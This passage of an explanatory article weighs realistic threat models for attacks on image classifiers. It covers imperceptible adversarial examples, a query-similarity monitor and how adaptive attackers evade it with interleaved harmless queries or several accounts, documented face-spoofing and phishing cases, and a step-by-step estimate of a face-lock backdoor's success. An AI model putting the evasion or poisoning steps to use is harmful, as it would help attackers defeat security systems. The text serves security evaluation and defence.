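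Benchmark inputs can be as large as those used in practice, or larger. In the survey, more than half of the participants worked with inputs of at most 1,000 values, fewer than in a CIFAR-10 image, and datasets like ImageNet were uncommon. But an input with 300 values might be a customer's payment history, and an experiment on small photographs provides little evidence about attacks on that kind of data.

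The survey has limits. Grosse and colleagues recruited English speakers, mostly in Europe and North America, through social media, online communities and personal contacts. They asked about all kinds of AI, not only image models, and relied on participants to describe their own systems correctly. The percentages show where an attacker would have the necessary access, not whether an attack would work, and they don't count access by employees or burglars.

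### Do researchers make it too easy for the attacker?

Some researchers think the usual threat model, in which an attacker starts with a given image and may change it only slightly, has little to do with security. More than 50 papers on defences used this model, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker had to make changes too small to notice.

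Attackers usually have easier options than making invisible changes to an image. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. At a face recognition checkpoint with a guard, a good mask would work better than patterned glasses that fool only the computer. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to evade detection, because their viewers don't mind obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign classifier should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist invisible changes, since the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

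Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers also judge defences too harshly. A new defence has to protect an isolated model from an attacker who knows everything and can query it without limit, while attack papers face less scrutiny. In one example, a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a model that looks for suspicious requests. The attack assumes the employee has full access to the model, which the hospital's IT staff would normally control. Anyone with that much access might not need an adversarial example.

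A simple defence outside the model is a monitor that compares each new image with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two are very similar. Most evasion attacks are easy to spot this way because they send many slightly different versions of one image. In 59 of 100 trials on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the monitor caught a gradient attack before it succeeded. On an adversarially trained model, it did so in 93 of 100, because the attack needed more attempts. Adversarial training and monitoring therefore work better together than their separate results would suggest.

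The monitor is much weaker against an attacker who expects it. When the attacker sent 35 harmless pictures between attempts, the gradient attack succeeded in 25 trials instead of 7. Eykholt and colleagues report that it succeeded almost every time with longer gaps, but they argue that the extra queries take time and money and that the attacker has to guess how many pictures the monitor stores. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts.

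The case for worst-case tests starts from this kind of adaptation. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that three studies by Carlini and his collaborators had shown 18 defences to be weaker than reported. A company can't assume that its model will stay secret either. Many companies build on published models, which an attacker can download and study. Eykholt and colleagues describe a badly configured server that exposed source code and login details belonging to Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. An intruder could have used these to download information about Clearview's models.

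An attacker with a copy of the model can prepare an image in private and send it once, and a successful transfer attack needs no test queries either. A monitor that looks for repeated attempts is useless in both cases, but it helps when the attacker has to learn from the product's answers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the attacker gets information, which varies between products. It makes sense to test the model in the worst case, then test the whole product with the access that outsiders have. A defence that only slows attackers down can still be worth using, provided its developers don't claim that it makes the model robust.

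The few well-documented real attacks mostly support the view that criminals choose simple methods. In 2018, two fraudsters deceived a face recognition system in China that was meant to protect the tax system. Eykholt and colleagues summarise an account from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, in which the pair made lifelike images from high-quality photographs of other people and fed them to the system through a phone that bypassed its camera. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices. The operators would have learned little about the risk of this kind of impersonation from measuring the system's robust accuracy at 8/255.

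Eykholt and colleagues also cite a study of a deployed detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A few pages seemed designed to evade the detector, but their makers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than published attack algorithms. Such evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't rule out the use of more sophisticated methods.

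### From "99% ASR" to a named product

Suppose a paper reports a backdoor with "99% ASR on CIFAR-10 and CelebA", and a company wants to know whether its face recognition lock is at risk. Before the 99% could describe this lock, someone would have to measure or establish the following:

1. Whether an outsider can alter the data or the base model that the manufacturer uses, and how many poisoned examples the attack would need there.
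2. Whether the backdoor survives the manufacturer's own training method and later updates.
3. How often a person wearing the trigger matches the director at the lock's actual threshold, and how often the same person matches with an unpoisoned model.
4. Whether a real object works as the trigger at the distances, angles and light levels found at the door, after the lock has compressed and cropped the picture.
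5. How often the attacker passes the check for a live person and any guard or receptionist.
6. How many attempts the lock allows, and whether innocent people set off the backdoor often enough to reveal it.

The first two decide whether there is a backdoor in the lock at all. If there is, the others determine how useful it would be. For example, suppose the camera captures the trigger well enough in 90% of attempts, the backdoor then works 99% of the time, the attacker passes the live-person check in 20% of those cases, and the receptionist fails to notice half the time. The chance of getting in on one attempt is

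0.90 × 0.99 × 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

If the attempts were independent and the lock allowed ten, the attacker would have about a 61% chance of getting in at least once. With a limit of three, the chance would be about 24%.
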